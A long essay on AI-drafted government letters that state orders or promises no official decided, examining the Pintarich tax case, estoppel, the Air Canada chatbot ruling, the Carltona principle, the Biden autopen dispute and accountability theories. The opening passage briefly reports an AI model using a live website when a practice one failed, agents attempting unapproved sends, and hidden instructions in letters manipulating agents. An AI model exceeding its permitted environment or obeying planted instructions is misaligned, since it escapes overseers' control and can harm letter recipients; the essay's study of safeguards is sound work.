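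The trial could answer questions that the Copilot workshop left open. The ministry could plant errors in a set of old letters and count how many the agents and the officials each catch. It could also record every attempt to send something without approval, including attempts that the software blocks. These tests should run on a system with no connection to the real mail server, because Anthropic's model used the live website when the practice one failed. A sender can also manipulate an agent through the text of a letter, for example by hiding instructions in it.

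### Why an AI's mistaken order might stay hidden

None of the cases described here involved a government's own AI issuing an order that staff obeyed against an official's wishes. The South African documents contained false references, the American notices had other causes, and Claude's false tip came from a company's test. The lack of such a case is weak evidence that these orders are rare, because an outsider would have trouble finding one.

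The South African references were discovered because the draft was public and anyone could look for the articles. A letter to one school is read only by that school, which usually cannot see the approved position behind it. An internal instruction may never be seen outside the department, and the staff who receive it have less reason to question it than a journalist would. If the minister agreed only to review payments but the private office emails a team to "pause the payments", the team will probably pause them.

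Even someone who notices a mistake may not learn that a language model caused it. Staff in New Zealand told the Copilot project team that they were unsure when to tell ministers and the public about their use of Copilot. The Crown Prosecution Service's tool deletes its working data once a letter is final. In either case, an office might correct the letter and apologise for a clerical error without finding out whether a person or a model wrote the wrong word.

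Sign-off can also hide an order that nobody had decided to give before it appeared in a draft. An official who approved the letter without reading it closely may find it easier to defend the order than to admit this. Her department may support her, especially if the order turns out to be sensible, and it then looks like an ordinary decision in the files.

The absence of reports proves little, as a rough calculation shows. In the invented example from the previous section, reviewers let through 16 faulty letters a month, or 192 a year. Suppose that for one in 500 of those letters, somebody notices the mistake, traces it to the drafting tool and makes it public. The department would then have about a 68% chance of going a year without a public case, despite sending 192 faulty letters.

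The same may be true of the companies that build agents. Mint cites an AI systems expert who told Reuters he suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. He gave no count, and his suspicion is hard to test from outside. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip in its own transcripts and plans to disclose more cases as it reads further. A government could similarly take a sample of letters it has sent and compare each instruction, permission and promise with the decision behind it.

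## Court rulings on official letters that say what no official decided

The recipient of an official letter sent by mistake may act on it before the office discovers the error, and a court may then have to decide whether the office can take the letter back. The best-known ruling on a computer-generated letter is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), which concerned a tax debt of more than a million Australian dollars. The letter came from a template of standard paragraphs, not a language model, but it was still an unintended directive because it contained a promise that nobody at the tax office had meant to make.

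### How the tax office came to send the letter

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. On 10 November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. Two weeks later his accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. The office gave the request to Ian Celantano, an officer authorised to use some of the Deputy Commissioner's powers.

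Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone early in December and came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Pintarich recalled Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, he had asked Pintarich to pay the tax of $821,762.75 in full while the office considered the interest. The judge in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), the Federal Court of Australia's first judgment in the case, thought both accounts could be true if "it" meant only the dispute over the unpaid tax, but accepted that Pintarich might have taken the word to include the interest.

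Celantano then typed some details into one of the office's templates, of which he said there were hundreds. The system created the letter and sent it from another location, so he never read it. In the letter, which went out on 8 December under the Deputy Commissioner's name, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest up to that date. This was about $317,700 less than the balance in the November statement. Celantano later told the court that the sentence about interest should not have been there, and he could not explain how it had got in.

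Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on 30 January. His accountant said the bank had agreed to lend only because of the letter. In February Celantano told the accountant that the agreement had covered only the tax. In May the office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it wrote that it had issued the December letter in error. It cancelled part of the interest in May 2016, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

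Reading the letter before it went out might have prevented all this. An automatic check of the kind that could have stopped the mistaken layoff notices might also have worked, because Celantano had entered a payment of $821,762.75 in the office's main system and the letter asked for $17,352.68 more.

### What counts as a decision

Pintarich applied for judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official has acted within the law. He argued that the Deputy Commissioner had already used the power to cancel interest in December 2014 and so could not decide the matter again in 2016. The court therefore had to determine whether anyone had made a decision about the interest when the letter went out.

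The first judge, Tracey, dismissed the claim. He thought the letter most naturally meant that the sum covered the tax and whatever interest would build up between December and January. On appeal, all three judges instead read it to mean that the office had agreed to take the sum in full settlement of both the tax and the interest.

Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He did not think he could cancel that much, because an internal policy limited officers of his rank to $75,000, although his legal authority had no limit. Months later he wrote a memo recommending that the office refuse most of the request.

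The majority took their test from a refugee case. A tribunal member had signed his ruling and handed it to staff, and later that day the applicant's adviser sent in more material. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the court only had to decide whether his ruling was already final. Kerr, the third appeal judge, thought a sentence from that case was a poor guide when the dispute was entirely about the officer's state of mind. He pointed to another ruling, about two organisations that wanted to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. Under that ruling, the local council decided to refuse one permit when it granted the other, even if no one at the council had consciously thought about the refusal. The majority replied that the polo case concerned a right of review and had unusual facts.

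Kerr would have asked whether Celantano was doing the agency's normal work and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was handling Pintarich's request, had the power to grant it and meant to send him a letter. Kerr compared him to an officer who dictates one thing, gets back a letter containing another, and signs it without checking. He thought an office should not be able to disown either letter. He noted that a court's order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended, and that there are procedures for correcting it.

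In October 2018 Australia's highest court, the High Court, declined to hear a further appeal because it thought the appeal had too little prospect of success (Huggins, 2018, *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*). This left the majority's ruling in force but did not mean the High Court endorsed its reasoning.

### Whether the office should be able to take the letter back

The tax statute strongly supports the majority's view. Parliament allowed the Commissioner to cancel interest on a late payment only if satisfied that certain conditions were met, such as special circumstances that made cancelling it fair. Nobody had considered whether Pintarich met any of them. If the letter had counted as a decision, the public would have lost about $317,700 because of a misplaced paragraph in a template, while other late payers still had to pay their interest.

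The rule can also protect the public. Suppose a widow asks the office to cancel her interest and receives a template refusal, although nobody has looked at her request. On the majority's reasoning, nobody has refused it, so the office still has to consider it. But she has no way of knowing this, so she may give up, or appeal and find there is no decision to appeal against.

Kerr's argument is strongest on fairness to someone who relied on the letter. Pintarich had asked for the terms in writing because he needed to show them to a lender, and his bank lent him money relying on the letter he received. Kerr worried that the ruling might let the office put its own interests ahead of the bank's. He also thought it artificial for the office to disown the sentence about interest while treating the payment date in the same letter as a real decision.

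The majority's rule also gives officers a reason not to read letters, because a letter that an officer reads carefully and approves commits the office, while the office may be free to withdraw one the officer never opened. The majority reduced this problem by saying that an office would usually need evidence to disown a letter. Celantano had notes of his phone calls from the days before the letter, and he kept working on the request afterwards, so the court did not have to rely on his word alone. An office that deletes its first drafts and working notes could find it much harder to prove what its staff had decided.

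Some evidence weighs against Pintarich on whether he relied on the letter. Between the letter and his payment, the office sent him three more statements of account showing that interest was still growing. The office later argued that these should have alerted him. That argument is fair but perhaps weak, because someone who has until 30 January to settle a debt for a reduced sum would expect the full balance to stay on the account until then.

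The office could have taken a third approach. Australian courts sometimes allow an agency to treat a decision with a serious legal error as having no effect, and to decide again. The office could have admitted that it made a decision in December and argued that the mistake made it invalid. It chose not to, so Kerr could not rule on that basis. This approach seems better than asking what the officer was thinking, because a recipient can argue about the legal conditions for a decision but usually knows nothing about an officer's thoughts. But it would not have compensated Pintarich for relying on the letter.

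The majority accepted that their ruling might seem unfair and make official letters less dependable, but they expected such cases to be rare. Huggins doubts this, citing a 2017 count of 29 legal provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that allow computers to make decisions. The count supports her doubt less than it seems to, because under those provisions the law itself authorises the computer to decide. AI drafting is closer to Pintarich's case, where a person was responsible for the decision and software only produced the letter. In the earlier invented example of a department that sends 800 AI-drafted letters a month, 16 went out with a material error, and any that contained an unapproved promise could lead to the same dispute.

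### The same letter drafted by a language model

Suppose Celantano had used a language model, and its draft had contained the same sentence about interest. Applying the two tests from 2018 to that draft gives these likely results:

| What the officer did | Majority's test | Kerr's test |
|---|---|---|
| Signed without reading | Probably no decision on the interest | Decision |
| Read the draft but overlooked the sentence | Probably no decision on the interest | Decision |
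| Understood the sentence and approved it | Decision | Decision |

The facts of the case most closely resemble an official signing a draft without reading it. A signature would probably have made little difference to the majority, since the judges said that the letter's having only a printed name did not affect the outcome. A signature shows that the officer chose to send the letter, but the majority held that the interest was a separate matter that needed its own conclusion, even though they accepted that Celantano had made up his mind about the payment date. A minister who signs two dozen replies a night may reach no conclusion about many of them, although officials with the necessary authority may have reached one earlier.

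If the officer read the draft but overlooked the sentence, she still reached no conclusion about the interest, so the majority's test should give the same result. She would find this harder to prove than Celantano, who could truthfully say that he had never seen his letter. An officer who opened the draft, changed the greeting and clicked "approve" would have to persuade a court that a sentence on her screen did not express her view. The doctors who edited faulty replies but left the errors in make her account believable, but a court would still want more evidence, such as a note she wrote before the letter recording what she had agreed.

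An officer might also misunderstand the sentence. Tracey, an experienced judge with the whole file before him, thought the payout figure covered only future interest. She could read it the same way and approve every word without deciding to cancel the interest already owed. Staff who know the background may be especially likely to make this mistake, because they read the letter with their intended meaning in mind. An office could guard against it by asking a colleague who has not seen the file to read the draft and say what she thinks the recipient will owe.

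When the officer understands the sentence and approves it, both tests are met, even if the software suggested cancelling the interest. It is still unclear how much thought the law requires. Tracey looked for "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", while the majority required only a mental process of reaching a conclusion. An official with no view of her own who finds a draft reasonable and signs it has probably done enough to satisfy the majority. But if she never considered the conditions in the statute, the office could later argue that her decision was unlawful. It would then matter a great deal whether the drafting tool had shown her those conditions or only a persuasive letter.

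### Holding a government to what it said

The appeal court did not rule on whether the tax office had to keep its promise. During the hearing, the judges asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter had created a contract or an estoppel. *Estoppel* is a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it to their detriment. Pintarich wanted to argue this, but all three judges held that it was too late, because the office might have brought different evidence if he had raised these arguments at the trial. Kerr added that the arguments were "not without potential merit".

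The office could have contested whether Pintarich had lost anything by relying on the letter, since he owed the tax anyway. His loss may have been the cost of borrowing in a hurry, or the chance to negotiate from a stronger position, rather than the $317,700. A court that wanted only to put him back where he would have been without the letter might have awarded far less than he was claiming.

In the United States, the leading case on whether mistaken official advice can entitle someone to government money is *Office of Personnel Management v Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him an out-of-date rule, and he took extra work as a school bus driver. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court ruled against him because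 the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them by law. If courts enforced mistaken advice, an official could in effect spend money that Congress had refused to spend. The court left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in other kinds of cases.

Richmond and Pintarich both relied on bad information from an official. No official could lawfully have paid Richmond, whatever the official intended, but Celantano had the power to cancel Pintarich's interest if the conditions were met. The worry that a mistake would override the legislature is therefore weaker in Pintarich's case, though it remains because nobody had checked the conditions.

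English law gives people more protection through the doctrine of *legitimate expectation*. A court can sometimes hold a public body to a clear and unqualified promise unless the body has a good enough reason to break it. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients a home for life at a particular care home, then decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise was so unfair that it was an abuse of power. Australian courts have not adopted this kind of protection.

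An English court would have focused less on what Celantano was thinking and more on what the tax office had led Pintarich to expect. Pintarich might still have lost, because he would have had to show a clear promise and the Australian majority thought the letter was open to more than one interpretation. In *R v Secretary of State for Education, ex parte Begbie* (1999), the Court of Appeal also said that courts should be slow to hold a public body permanently to a mistaken statement. In Pintarich's favour, the tax office told him about its mistake only after he had borrowed the money and paid.

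Companies cannot disown their statements as easily. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate.

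It was enough for the tribunal that Air Canada had given Moffatt wrong information on its own website and that he had reasonably relied on it, so it did not have to ask whether anyone at the airline had decided to offer the discount. The chatbot's reply contained a link to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a website against another. By that reasoning, the tax office's later statements of account might not have defeated a claim by Pintarich either. However, the ruling does not bind other courts, and the sum was small.

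Courts often treat governments differently from companies because officials get their powers from legislation and spend public money. A company can decide to honour a mistaken discount and bear the cost itself. If an official could bind the government by mistake, she could give herself powers that the legislature had withheld. Holding the government to a mistake could also harm other people, for example if a planning officer's letter allowed a building that the neighbours had a legal right to oppose.

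These reasons are much better arguments against enforcing a mistaken promise than against paying for the harm it caused. Australian law already makes this distinction in some cases. In *Shaddock v Parramatta City Council* (1981), the High Court held a council liable to buyers of land because it had failed to mention its own road-widening plans when answering a written inquiry, but the council did not have to give up the road. The head teacher who was wrongly told that she "must" keep her old tablets would need an even smaller remedy. The department could correct the letter and pay for the storage and insurance without any official exceeding a power or any third party losing a right.

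### What Australia has changed since

After the High Court declined to hear Pintarich's appeal, a senator asked the tax office how taxpayers could rely on its letters. Huggins reports that Neil Olesen, the office's Second Commissioner, agreed that sending an automated letter in error was not a good look. Olesen said the office would take steps to make its computer-generated letters reliable, but Huggins does not report what they were.

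In some areas of law, Parliament had already dealt with a related problem by treating a computer's actions as an official's own. One example is the Federal Court of Australia case *Haque v Secretary Department of Social Services (Centrelink)* (2024). When Md Zahidul Haque left the country in November 2022, the benefits agency sent him a notice suspending his jobseeker payment. Both sides accepted that a computer program had produced the notice. Under section 6A of the social security law, a decision by such a program counts as the Secretary's decision, so nobody needs to prove that an official had thought about it. The judge did not cite, follow or limit Pintarich's case.

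Section 6A would probably not have helped Pintarich even if tax law had contained a similar rule. It covers programs that an agency uses to make decisions, but the tax office used its template to write a letter. A language model that drafts a reply for an official to approve is also used for writing. If its draft misstates the official's decision, there is no computer decision for the law to attribute to anyone.

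Haque's case also shows how long an error in standard wording can go uncorrected. In September 2023 the agency's letter about his appeal rights referred him to the Social Security Appeals Tribunal, which had merged into another tribunal in July 2015. The judge told the agency to review its notices.

The *Instructor Guidance Note* from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, advises agencies that want new laws to let them automate decisions. Under the note, last updated on 5 March 2026, a computer system may make a decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it. The legislation must also make a human being, named by position, ultimately responsible, typically by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The note also says that an agency with its own legal personality can sometimes be named instead, which seems inconsistent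 with requiring a human being.

The note defines automated decision-making broadly enough to include recommendations, summaries and commentary on the law for an official who makes the final decision. Some AI drafting tools would fall within that definition. But express legal authority is needed only when the system itself decides. An agency could therefore give officers like Celantano a language model without any change in the law, as long as the officers made the decisions. The note is presented as a starting point for people who prepare legislation, not as official policy.

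The government is also working on a general framework for automated decision-making. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it, according to *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 21 July 2026). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* links the plan to the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system raised welfare debts. A royal commission into the scandal recommended better legal and ethical rules for automation. A separate duty to disclose some automated decisions takes effect in December 2026.

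The public often cannot tell where agencies use automation. iTnews reports that the information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and nine more mentioned automation without confirming that they used it. None published guidelines or policies on how they used it.

Parliament has been considering bills with opposing effects. One, on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, would let computers make "evaluative determinations". According to iTnews, the bill's explanatory memorandum defines these to include cases where someone exercises a discretion or forms "a state of mind". The majority in 2018 required a conclusion in an officer's mind before accepting that a decision existed, but under this bill software could produce the legal equivalent of that conclusion. Ed Santow, a former human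 rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions under the scheme would be harder to review.

A bill that the Senate has passed takes the opposite approach. It would require the health department's tool for sorting older people into levels of care funding to support assessors' professional judgement instead of replacing it. The department has used the tool since November 2025, and assessors cannot override its result. A Senate inquiry heard that people had asked for 834 internal reviews. The lower house had not passed the bill when iTnews reported in July. Unlike Celantano, these assessors may have reached a conclusion about the person they assessed, but the official result can still contradict it.

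In September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to set one standard for the whole of government, with human oversight and the power to override high-risk automated decisions. The bill would also create a public register of automated systems under the Commonwealth Ombudsman and give people a right to have a decision reviewed quickly (Kate Chaney, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026). Someone in Pintarich's position might not be able to use that right, because the majority held that his letter recorded no decision about the interest, and he was not complaining that a computer had made one.

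## Authority, signatures and accountability for machine-drafted texts

Pintarich lost because no officer had decided to cancel his interest, and it made no difference that a template had produced the letter. Most official letters, too, are not written by the person named at the bottom. Courts have long accepted this practice, provided someone with authority made the decision that the letter reports. Drafting with a language model can make it harder to find anyone who decided what the letter says.

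### Officials who act in a minister's name

During the Second World War, the British government took over a factory under emergency regulations. The owner asked the courts whether the minister had personally authorised the seizure, according to PastPaperHero's *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a study note for law students. The minister had not, but the Court of Appeal upheld the order in 1943. Slides from the barristers' chambers FTB (2020) quote the court's practical reason, that a minister's functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

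Under the *Carltona principle*, an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own. The minister does not have to grant the official any power, as delegation would require, and remains responsible for what the official does. Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, added that a minister who left an important matter to someone too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament. This accountability to Parliament was the main protection for the owner in that case, because Lord Greene also held that courts could check only whether the government had stayed within its powers and acted in good faith, according to the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*. Courts now examine such decisions more closely.

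The principle has limits. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the order was invalid, because Parliament had meant the Secretary of State to consider each case personally. Northern Ireland had no ministers when officials there decided a planning application for a waste incinerator. Its Court of Appeal held that the department had no power to act without a minister, according to Judiciary NI's *Summary of judgment*.

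Lord Greene's practical reason would also apply to software, since a minister has no more time to write 800 letters a month than to inspect factories. His point about Parliament applies less well. A minister can choose an official senior enough for the work, and that official can object to an instruction, explain a decision and face discipline. A language model has no office, rank or career. The minister could still answer to Parliament for choosing the software, much as for choosing an unsuitable clerk. But if a sentence in a letter caused trouble, perhaps nobody below the minister could explain why it was written.

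English courts do not seem to have extended Carltona to a language model. Parliament has sometimes legislated separately for computers. For example, the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. That provision would have been unnecessary if Carltona already covered machines, though Parliament may have included it only to remove doubt.

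Ordinary drafting tools rarely raise the question of authority, because an official approves the letter and the Carltona principle allows that official to act on the minister's behalf. The question becomes important when an AI agent sends a letter that nobody has approved.

### What a president may leave to a machine

The US Constitution requires a president who approves a bill to sign it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) that a president can do this by telling a subordinate to affix his signature, for example with an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature in ink. Its lawyers relied on an old rule of English law. By 1701 a judge had held that if a man authorises someone else to write his name on a bill of exchange, the signature is as good as his own. The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does “Sign”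 Mean?* discusses President Obama's later arrangement to have a bill signed this way while he was abroad.

The permission covers only the physical act. The Office of Legal Counsel stressed that a president cannot delegate the decision to approve a bill. Its opinion also collects earlier advice on how an official can use a mechanical signature and still make the decision:

- In 1824 the Treasury Secretary was too ill to write. The Attorney General let him use a stamp if he kept it himself and either applied it or watched someone else do so. This advice assumed that he could see well enough to stop anyone substituting one paper for another.
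- In 1917 the Farm Loan Commissioner wanted an engraved signature on bonds. The acting Attorney General agreed, provided that the signature was the Commissioner's "own conscious and deliberate act" and that he had satisfied himself that the certificate was true.
- In 1954 the Office of Legal Counsel suggested that the president sign one memorandum naming a group of new US marshals, after which staff could add his signature to their commissions mechanically.

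The opinion gives little support to an official who signs an AI draft without reading it, even if she signs by hand. An autopen only adds a signature to a text that people have already settled, while a drafting tool writes the text itself. The official faces a danger close to the one that worried the Attorney General in 1824, because she may approve the letter she expects instead of the one on her screen.

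The 1954 shortcut of approving documents as a group from a list of names would also work badly for most letters. A marshal's commission only appoints a named person to a named office, so the president can see from the list what he is approving. A minister could not see from a list of 200 recipients what their AI-drafted replies promise. To approve the replies as a group, she would need a list of the commitments in each one, or a single decision that applied to them all.

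### The dispute over President Biden's autopen

The same distinction between signing and deciding is central to a dispute about the pardons and other documents that carried President Biden's mechanical signature. In October 2025, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee released a staff report. *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), from James Comer's office, summarises their case that Biden's health had declined and that aides had exercised presidential authority without his direct authorisation. The committee's *Oversight End of Year 2025* (2025) later added that some staff did not know who was authorising the signatures.

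The committee declared the autopen actions void unless there was evidence that Biden himself had taken them. But Fortune (2025) noted that the Republicans gave no concrete example of a policy enacted without his knowledge. President Trump went further and announced that every such document was "null, void, and of no further force or effect", quoted in Inquisitr's *Federal Judge Blocks Donald Trump's Efforts to Transfer Death Row Inmates*.

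Biden has called the claims "ridiculous and false", according to PBS's *House Republicans unveil Biden autopen report but offer little new information*. In his memoir, he describes long conversations with senior staff before the pardon of Anthony Fauci, his former medical adviser, and writes, "So I decided to offer Dr. Fauci a preemptive pardon" (quoted in RadarOnline's *Joe Biden Reveals He Rushed to Pardon Dr. Fauci in Final Hours* (2026)). Biden has an obvious interest in saying he made the decision himself, but he is also best placed to know whether he did.

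Critics have also pointed to the pardon of Biden's son Hunter, which the president signed by hand. The columnist John Green (2026) suggests in *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden’s Pardons?* that Biden may not have known about many of the other pardons. The handwritten signature is weak evidence of that, since a president with thousands of documents to issue might well sign only his son's in person.

It is less clear who decided the large batches of clemency grants. Biden told the New York Times in July 2025 that he had approved the standards for deciding who qualified, and the newspaper reported that he had not approved each name. A Justice Department lawyer wrote in 1926 that, when a president's printed signature appears on a commission, the record should show that he chose the person named. If that test applied to clemency, approving standards would not meet it. But a president can pardon a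 class of people, as Jimmy Carter did in 1977 for men who had evaded the Vietnam draft. Biden made the decisions if his staff only matched prisoners to his standards, but the staff arguably made some of them if they had to judge who deserved mercy.

A minister might decide to grant every school's request for an extra week to file a form, and let AI write the replies. Each correct reply would carry out her decision, but a reply that gave a school two weeks would go beyond it, even if she had approved the whole system.

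For now, the pardons stand. Green, who thinks they are unconstitutional, conceded in June 2026 that Trump's declaration had changed nothing in practice and that nobody had adjudicated the matter. In July Trump said he respected Fauci's pardon, although he still questioned the autopen (The Western Journal's *Alert* (2026)). CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cites unnamed sources who said prosecutors in Washington had dropped a criminal investigation because they could not find a "legal hook". The US attorney there, Jeanine Pirro, would not confirm this and said her department "cannot comment on ongoing investigations" (FOX 2 Detroit's *DOJ signals it’s still digging into Biden autopen use* (2026)).

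The law seems to favour Biden's side. A federal appeals court said in 2024, in *Rosemond v Hudgins*, that clemency does not have to be in writing. Courts also generally presume that officials have acted properly until someone shows otherwise. The committee's rule would reverse that presumption. Applied to ordinary letters, it would let an office escape its promises by keeping poor records, and the recipient would have no way to supply the missing records. It is fairer to make the office prove that nobody decided to send the letter.

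### What it means to hold someone to account

When a legally valid letter is wrong, someone has to answer for it. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for instance, often has no power to punish a department but can prompt parliament to put pressure on the minister.

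Bovens argues that accountability requires the actor to face possible consequences, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He also distinguishes accountability from transparency, so by his definition the Department for Education's public record of its drafting tool is useful to a forum but does not by itself hold anyone to account.

A language model cannot fill the actor's role. If asked why it wrote "must", it will produce a plausible explanation, but this is new text and may not describe what produced the earlier text. The department can withdraw the model to protect later recipients, but nobody will have justified the letter. An official who knows that an auditor may ask about a letter also has a reason to check it now. Accountability therefore depends on the people around the model. There are three well-known arguments that such systems make it harder to hold those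 people responsible.

### Many hands

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described the *problem of many hands* in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Bovens adds that some of them move on before anyone discovers that their ideas worked badly. AI drafting involves even more contributors, including the supplier, whoever wrote the tool's standing instructions and whoever loaded the briefing documents.

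Bovens describes four ways for a forum to assign responsibility within an organisation. It can hold the whole organisation responsible, start with the person at the top, treat every member as responsible, or judge each person by what he or she did. He considers the last the fairest way to decide punishment. Questioning the organisation is often easier, though, because an outsider does not first have to work out who did what.

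Drafting software could also reduce the problem if it stored each version, because the record would show whether "must" came from the model, the drafter or a manager. On paper, a phrase can pass through six versions without anyone recording who added it. In Thompson's view, even when many people are involved, officials are responsible for what they cause or fail to prevent, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their own fault.

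### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we usually hold a machine's operator or maker responsible because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even when everyone has been careful. If responsibility requires control, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

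The unpredictability of a model's output is a much weaker argument against holding people responsible when an official can read the letter before it has any effect. The official doesn't need to know how the model works to see that "must" differs from "may". Managers cannot predict each error, but they know that language models make errors, so anyone who adopts a tool without testing how many errors get past its reviewers has taken a foreseeable risk.

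Matthias's argument is stronger for an agent that sends messages by itself, because nobody reads the text before it goes out. Even then, somebody chose to give the agent access to the mail system. A gap in responsibility could still remain if the office had tested the agent properly and restricted what it could send, but the agent failed in a way nobody had seen before. In that case it may be wrong to punish an individual, but the department can still explain what happened and compensate the recipient.

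### The reviewer who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little real control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish studied accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

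A reviewer of AI drafts who has no say over the tool or her workload could easily take the blame for errors she had little power to prevent. South Africa's communications department, for example, suspended two officials over false references that the minister had also missed.

Suspending those officials may have been fair, since checking the document may have been their job. Some reviewers have real control over what is sent, and they would have less reason to take care if their office never blamed them. To judge how much control a reviewer had, a forum can ask whether she had the approved decision in front of her, enough time to compare it with the draft, and the authority to stop the letter. If she had all three and simply clicked "approve", most of the blame for the missed error is hers, but more of it belongs to the manager who arranged the work if she was given four minutes and no copy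 of the decision.

### One faulty instruction and five people

In an invented example, officials propose a review of a hardship grant for families. The minister writes on their paper, "Agree to review. Report back in March." Her private secretary uses a drafting tool to turn this into an instruction to the payments team. The tool adds a sentence, "Please pause payments until the review is complete", perhaps because the team paused payments during earlier reviews.

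A policy manager clears an AI draft, and it goes out in a deputy director's name. The payments team leader then stops Friday's payments to 400 families. This is an unintended directive, because no authorised official meant to stop the payments.

| Person | What he or she could have known | What he or she could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Private secretary (drafter) | The minister's exact words | Deleted the sentence about payments |
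| Policy manager (reviewer) | That a review doesn't require a pause | Asked to see the minister's note |
| Deputy director (signatory) | That nobody had proposed a pause | Asked who had decided on it |
| Supplier | That the tool sometimes adds instructions | Warned customers, or made the tool flag sentences without a source |
| Team leader (subordinate) | That 400 families were expecting money | Phoned before stopping the payments |

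The private secretary could have prevented the mistake most easily, because he had both texts and needed only a minute to compare them. The policy manager's share of the responsibility depends on her working conditions. If the minister's note was attached, she should have noticed the difference. But if the draft arrived without the note at the end of a day with 40 other drafts, she is close to the position Elish describes.

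The deputy director could not reasonably check every word of every email, but stopping payments to 400 families is unusual enough that the deputy director should have asked about it. The supplier could not have predicted this sentence, but it could have found in testing that the tool tends to add instructions. It would be much more at fault if it had known this and kept quiet. The table omits the manager who bought the tool and set the reviewers' workload, and an inquiry might too, because that manager never handled the email.

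Different forums would also question different people. Parliament would start with the minister, who made no mistake but has to explain what her department did. The families could complain to an ombudsman about the department without having to identify who caused the delay. Inside the department, managers could then look at what each official did. If they disciplined only the policy manager, the same thing could happen to her replacement.

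### When a subordinate should ask

The team leader followed an instruction from a senior official, as organisations normally need people to do. If he questioned every email, the work would stop. But some systems expect subordinates to raise their doubts. Under German law, a federal civil servant who doubts that an order is lawful must tell his immediate superior. If the order stands and he still has doubts, he must tell the next superior up. If that superior confirms the order, the civil servant must generally obey and is no longer personally responsible. He can ask for the confirmation in writing. He need not obey if carrying out the order would violate human dignity or be a crime that he could recognise.

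In Britain, the senior official responsible for a department's money must ask the minister for a written direction before carrying out a spending proposal that fails certain tests, such as value for money.

Both procedures are for orders that a superior may have intended. An unintended directive can be lawful and good value, so both procedures may miss it. Asking "Did you mean this?" should be easier than asking "Is this legal?", because it doesn't imply wrongdoing. A department can encourage such questions by telling staff that they are part of the job.

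Subordinates can reasonably comply at once with an instruction that is routine, easy to reverse and consistent with what the team already knows. They should seek confirmation when an instruction could quickly harm people, would be hard to undo, or contradicts the last known decision, but in an emergency they may have to act first and confirm afterwards. For example, a head teacher who receives an official warning about a gas leak should clear the building and then phone to check the warning.

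Suppose one instruction in 200 misstates a decision and checking each instruction by phone takes ten minutes. Checking all 200 would take about 33 hours. If only ten stop payments or have similarly serious effects, checking those would take less than two hours and cover the most damaging errors.

The team leader should also ask the private office, "What exactly did the minister decide?", because someone then has to look at the note to answer. If he instead asks the deputy director, "Should we really pause the payments?", she may look at the same faulty email and say yes. He should take the phone number from the staff directory rather than from the email, in case the email is a hoax.

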